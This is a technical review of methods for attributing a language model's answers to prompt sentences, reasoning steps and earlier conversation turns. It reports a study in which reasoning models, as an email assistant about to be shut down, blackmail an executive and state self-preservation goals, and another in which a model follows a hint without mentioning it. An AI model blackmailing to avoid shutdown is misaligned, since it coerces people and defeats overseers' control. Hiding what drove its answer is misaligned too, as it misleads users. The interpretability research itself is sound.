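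Training can also make citations too long, because longer citations tend to get higher rewards. The best of ten citations tended to be slightly longer, and a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, its citations grew from about 84 to 153 tokens, and F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the preferred ones, which raised F1 to 71.5.

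However, the F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support the statement. They are evidence that a reward based on influence leads to better-supported citations, but not that the trained model cites the sentences that influenced it. Testing that would require computing the reward for the model's citations on new prompts.

### Prompts unlike the training examples

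A predictor trained on ablation results shares the limits of those ablations. AT2 learns from the same kind of random masks as ContextCite, so it is trained to predict the same average effects. If many training prompts contained repeated facts, the measured effect of each copy would be small, and AT2 would learn to predict small effects.

Its coefficients are also specific to one model, so a new version of that model may need another 64,000 runs. ESCI is even more specialised, because each trained version covers one kind of task and at most 24 prompt sentences.

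A predictor's errors on prompts unlike its training data are hard to notice, because its scores look the same whether or not they are accurate. AT2's general training set, for example, contains only prompts of up to 10,000 characters, or somewhat under 2,000 words, while the documents with planted instructions in *AttnTrace* average more than 10,000 words. With ContextCite, by contrast, a few held-out masks can reveal that the surrogate fits a particular prompt badly.

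For an important answer, two extra runs provide a basic check of the predicted scores, one without the highest-scoring sentences and one with only those. If the response stays just as likely in the first run, or becomes much less likely in the second, the ablations are worth running on that prompt.

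## What changes when the model wrote the sentences itself?

Deleting a sentence that the model wrote often has little effect, because the text that followed from it stays in the context. This matters for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and for agents, which reread their own earlier messages at every turn. Suppose a model reasons about the footbridge as follows before it answers "1974":

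- t1: The council planned the replacement for 1974.
- t2: So the town replaced the bridge in 1974.

If we delete t1 and keep t2, the answer stays almost as probable, even though the model might never have written t2 without t1. Deleting s2, the prompt sentence about the council's plan, changes little for the same reason, so the user can't tell from the scores which part of the prompt led to the mistake.

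Deleting s2 mainly lowers the probability of the reasoning, because the model is then unlikely to write t1. Scoring only the answer leaves out this effect. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together includes it, but also counts sentences as important when the model discussed them and then rejected them.

### Influence that survives deletion

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, show how a deleted prompt sentence can still influence a model's answer through its reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the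 first i sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

Keeping more of the reasoning sentences made the model give the hinted answer more often. The rate usually rose gradually, so no single sentence accounted for most of the effect. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often. Part of the hint's influence was therefore that the model expressed fewer doubts, and scores for the sentences it did write can't measure that.

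Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how reasoning affects the prompt's scores. Qwen3-8B correctly found several facts in a long context, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. They explained its answers with AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through the model's layers. With reasoning, the share of importance on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. The recovery rate, which is the share of key prompt tokens that rank in the top 10% of the prompt by importance, fell from 26% to 9%.

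### Resampling the rest of the trace

Instead of keeping the later text, one can have the model write it again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score a reasoning sentence Si in four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before Si and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence Ti.
2. Cut the trace just after Si and do the same.
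3. From the first set, drop the continuations in which Ti means roughly the same as Si. The test is whether the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches the median for all sentence pairs in the dataset.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The score is the divergence

importance(Si) = KL( p(A′ | Ti ≉ Si), p(A) )

where A′ is the answer in the first set, A is the answer in the second, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". KL is defined as in ARC-JSD, but the sum runs over all possible answers.

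In one of their problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked toward 20, counting four for each digit, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three. Suppose 70% of the continuations that include a certain sentence end in 19 and the rest in 20, and these shares reverse when another sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × log(0.7/0.3), or 0.34 nats. It would also be 0.34 if including the sentence lowered the share ending in 19 from 70% to 30%.

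Sampling noise limits what this score can detect. With two possible answers, comparing two sets of 100 runs gives a score of about 0.01 nats on average even if the sentence has no effect. The noise is greater if the model nearly always writes the same sentence at that point, because few continuations then remain after the third step.

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics questions that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sentences in which the model plans, or expresses doubt and backtracks, mattered more than those in which it recalls facts or calculates.

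An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, ranks the sentences differently. By this measure, calculations had the largest effect. Suppose the model decides to check its count of binary digits another way. If it had to answer right then, it would probably still say 20, so the decision seems unimportant. But when it can continue, it carries out the check and can correct itself.

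Resampling scores also depend on the choice of questions. If a model always reaches the same answer to a question, every sentence in its reasoning scores zero, even one that the answer logically requires, because the score measures only how much a sentence changes the final answer.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence once doesn't keep its idea out of the trace, because the model may restate the idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues studied this with a scenario in which an executive is about to shut down an AI email assistant that has read about his affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

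A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds that its idea survives when the text is regenerated. Each round regenerates the text from that sentence onward and finds the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, the next round cuts the trace at the new sentence and regenerates from there. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", lasted about one to four rounds, the fewest of any sentence type in all four models.

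A stricter score, which they call counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

importance++(Si) = KL( p(A′ | Tj ≉ Si for every j ≥ i), p(A) )

All types of sentence looked about equally important under the ordinary score, but plans stood out under the stricter one. Statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter score, too little to distinguish from no effect with 100 runs. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements probably rationalise the decision to blackmail rather than cause it. They add that they observed only text, so their method can't establish what happens inside the model.

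The stricter score is also biased, because it selects continuations by what the model writes later. A trace that ends in a polite appeal to the executive will rarely contain a plan to threaten him. Keeping only traces where the plan stays absent therefore partly selects traces that ended differently for other reasons, which makes plans look more important than they are. The result for self-preservation is safer, since this bias would normally raise a score rather than lower it.

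Their experiments are also relevant to ablation by replacement. They inserted sentences that express, for example, doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand or took them from other traces, and sampled others from the model at the same point in the trace. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the sampled ones. Sampled sentences also changed the rate of blackmail much more. Some of this difference may be due to content, because a sampled sentence can refer to the situation more specifically than a stock phrase such as "I'm not sure". Still, a small effect from a handwritten replacement is weak evidence that the original sentence didn't matter.

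### Resampling and deletion compared

Resampling a trace of 144 sentences with 100 continuations per sentence requires 14,400 continuations. The runs that start after one sentence also serve as the runs that start before the next. An average continuation covers half of the trace, or about 2,100 tokens, so the model generates about 30 million tokens. Deleting each sentence once and keeping the rest takes 144 forward passes over about 4,200 tokens each, or 0.6 million tokens. Resampling therefore needs about 50 times as many operations, and takes longer still because the model generates tokens one at a time. Macar and colleagues consider resampling more suitable for offline analysis than for monitoring a model as it runs.

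The alternative needs little computation. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replace a span of reasoning with padding tokens, keep everything after it, and measure the change in the log-probability of the final answer. Scoring spans such as "23 + 45 = 68" takes five to ten forward passes per solution.

In their school mathematics problems, chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the unimportant ones, while sentences that set up an equation were less common among the most important spans. Bogdan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with plans more important than calculations. The difference in method can explain this. Resampling gives a calculation little importance because the model, free to continue after the calculation is removed, can redo it. Masking a plan leaves in place the steps that carry it out, so the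 answer hardly changes and the plan gets little importance.

Masking scores can still be useful. Khandoga and colleagues used them to give important tokens more weight in training, which raised the accuracy of three small models by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy. The final gain was statistically significant for only one model.

Using masking to decide which sentences to resample would save computation but miss many plans. It may be better to resample at every twelfth sentence, which takes 1,200 continuations for this trace, and then look more closely wherever the answers shift. This can miss two opposite shifts between neighbouring sampling points.

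### Passing credit back to the prompt

Resampling shows which reasoning steps matter, but a user may also want to know which sentences of the prompt led to those steps. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace (ICML 2026), first explains the answer, then the reasoning that the answer relied on.

FlashTrace starts from the vectors that tokens pass to one another inside the model. If a token contributes z to a vector y, its score is

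max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. The score is thus the amount by which y would shrink without z. Earlier methods repeat this for every token they explain, so explaining M tokens in a text of N tokens takes M × N calculations.

FlashTrace adds up the vectors of all M tokens in the span and scores contributions to the sum. This saves most of the computation because, in an attention head, token j contributes to token i the attention weight αij times a vector vj that doesn't depend on i. Its contribution to the whole span is vj × Σi αij, so the method computes each vj only once. However, contributions to different tokens can cancel in the sum if they point in opposite directions, and taking the maximum with zero discards opposing influence.

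To reach the prompt, FlashTrace makes a second pass:

1. Explain the answer. This gives each prompt token a share w0 of the importance and leaves a share ρ for the reasoning.
2. Explain the reasoning, weighting each of its tokens by the importance it received in the first pass. This gives new shares w1.
3. Give each prompt token the final score w0 + ρ × w1.

Suppose the first pass on the footbridge answer gives 2% to s2, 3% to the irrelevant sentence s4 about the Saturday market, and 90% to the reasoning. If the second pass gives 30% to s2 and 2% to s4, their final scores are 29% and 5%. The method can make further passes, but Pan and colleagues found one extra pass sufficient.

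FlashTrace explained a span of 5,000 tokens in under 20 seconds, while the fastest older method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), which works token by token, took over 38 minutes. The speedup is smaller for short reasoning. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, while tracing every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds and was slightly more faithful.

FlashTrace improved recovery most when the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. It ranked 51% to 76% of the key tokens in the top 10%, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 25%. On simpler retrieval tasks, its lead over IFR was often small.

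Walker and Ewetz pass credit back through a graph that links each generated piece of text to the prompt and to all earlier pieces. The weights of the links into each piece add up to one. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results gives the prompt's total influence. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. Pan and colleagues object that building the full graph takes too much computation for long contexts.

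*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second pass by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-text markers replace the tokens being scored, keeping the response fixed. It then divides the measured difference in log-probability among those tokens, using the slope between the two runs rather than a gradient method's derivative at the original input. In the earlier logistic example, the derivative badly underestimated the drop in log-probability, but this slope gives it exactly. The token scores can be positive or negative and add up to the total difference, so summing them over a sentence gives that sentence's score.

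The table gives RISE scores for Qwen3-8B. RISE removes the highest-scoring tokens first and tracks how quickly the probability of the reasoning and answer falls; lower scores are better.

| Task | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find eight values of one key | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Find the values of eight keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Longest variable chains | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
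| HotpotQA | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace did better on the three that ask for several keys. The test suits DeltaTrace because both use the probability of the whole response, whereas FlashTrace starts from the answer. The seven methods tested did not include ContextCite, so these results don't show how DeltaTrace or FlashTrace compares with a surrogate.

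### Following a claim through a conversation

Agents repeat and condense information over many turns. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. When they scored the whole conversation at once, the turn just before the claim ranked highest, although it confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier turn, in which the agent judged the customer eligible based on a health reason the customer had given and an insurance field in a booking record.

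Tokengeist finds such paths by applying an existing scoring method repeatedly:

1. Score all earlier turns for the claim, giving each turn the score of its best sentence, and keep the top three.
2. Stop at any turn that the user or the system prompt supplied.
3. From a tool's output, go directly to the assistant turn that called the tool.
4. For an assistant turn, score the turns before it and continue, up to eight steps back.
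5. Remove links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

The fourth step explains the whole assistant turn, including parts unrelated to the claim. If one turn discusses both a flight and a hotel, a claim about the hotel may be traced back to text about the flight. FlashTrace reduces this problem by weighting the reasoning tokens by their importance to the answer.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims in 685 conversations from two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. The table gives the F1 score for links between turns, averaged over four open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

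| Scoring method | ConFETTI, one pass | ConFETTI, turn by turn | TauBench, one pass | TauBench, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 38.4 | 70.3 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 40.2 | 72.4 | 18.1 | 54.5 |
| ContextCite, 64 masks | 38.1 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 48.6 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 26.7 | 37.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Turn-by-turn tracing helps ContextCite almost as much as it helps the attention methods. Some of the gain comes from the fixed rule for tool outputs, which needs no scoring. For average attention, this rule alone raises the ConFETTI score from 38.4 to 56.7 and the TauBench score from 18.8 to 30.4.

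The method also raised the share of original sources found on TauBench from 18% to 87% for average attention and AT2. However, tracing with embedding similarity found 76.5% even though it got most of the links wrong, so finding the right source is much easier than recovering the path to it.

A single pass also misses more sources when they are many turns back. On ConFETTI, a single pass with average attention found 65% of sources that were one link away and within four turns. It found 30% of those two or three links away and also within four turns, and 32% of those one link away but at least ten turns back. Turn-by-turn tracing helps with both problems because it replaces one long search with several short ones.

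Average attention was better than ContextCite at locating the relevant words within a turn. Its span F1, which measures word overlap with the reference passages, was 45.7 to 48.2 on ConFETTI, compared with 40.0 to 40.6 for ContextCite. The ranking was less consistent for links, where ContextCite did better on two of the four models on TauBench. Each ContextCite call takes 64 forward passes, compared with one for average attention. Tracing a TauBench claim took about 70 seconds with ContextCite and 1.2 seconds with average attention.

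Tang and colleagues suggest that ContextCite found few sources in a single pass because a typical ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences, more than the 64 masks. But by the earlier estimate of 2k ln d, 64 masks should be enough to find about seven influential sentences. Repetition may be a bigger reason, because the same booking number can appear in the customer's message, the tool call and the tool's output.

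### Do the reference labels favour attention?

GPT models produced the labels by reading the conversations. One model chose the claims, and four annotated where each came from. A majority vote selected most of the final labels, and people settled the 1.1% of claims on which no two models agreed closely enough. Three of the researchers also reviewed a sample of 100. None of this used attention weights or ablations, so the labels don't favour either kind of method by design.

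The labels may still favour attention methods in practice, because they record where information came from, not what would change the output. If a booking number appears three times, the labels still include its original source. An ablation method loses points if it correctly finds that deleting that source has no effect, while an attention method can give weight to all three copies. The choice of claims probably adds to this advantage, since the annotators preferred specific details such as numbers, dates and amounts, which a model often copies directly. Tang and colleagues also chose the 85% threshold using the attention methods and applied it to ContextCite unchanged.

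Embedding similarity would have done better if the labels simply rewarded matching text. ContextCite's lead on some models also suggests that any bias in the link scores is modest. Bias could more easily explain the gap in span F1, which is only about five to eight points on ConFETTI.

On TauBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant turns and smaller open models scored them, so the scores don't directly measure what influenced GPT-4.1. Tang and colleagues therefore had two of the scoring models rewrite the assistant turns, then used each model to explain the text it had written. Turn-by-turn tracing again did better than a single pass. But the recorded user messages often no longer fitted the new replies, and the full reference path remained intact for only 319 to 398 of the 3,099 TauBench claims.

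Regeneration could also test influence more directly. One would change the insurance field in the booking record, regenerate the later assistant turns, and check whether the assistant still promises a refund. A simulated customer would have to answer the new replies to keep the conversation coherent. This adds another source of random variation, so the test would need repeated runs.
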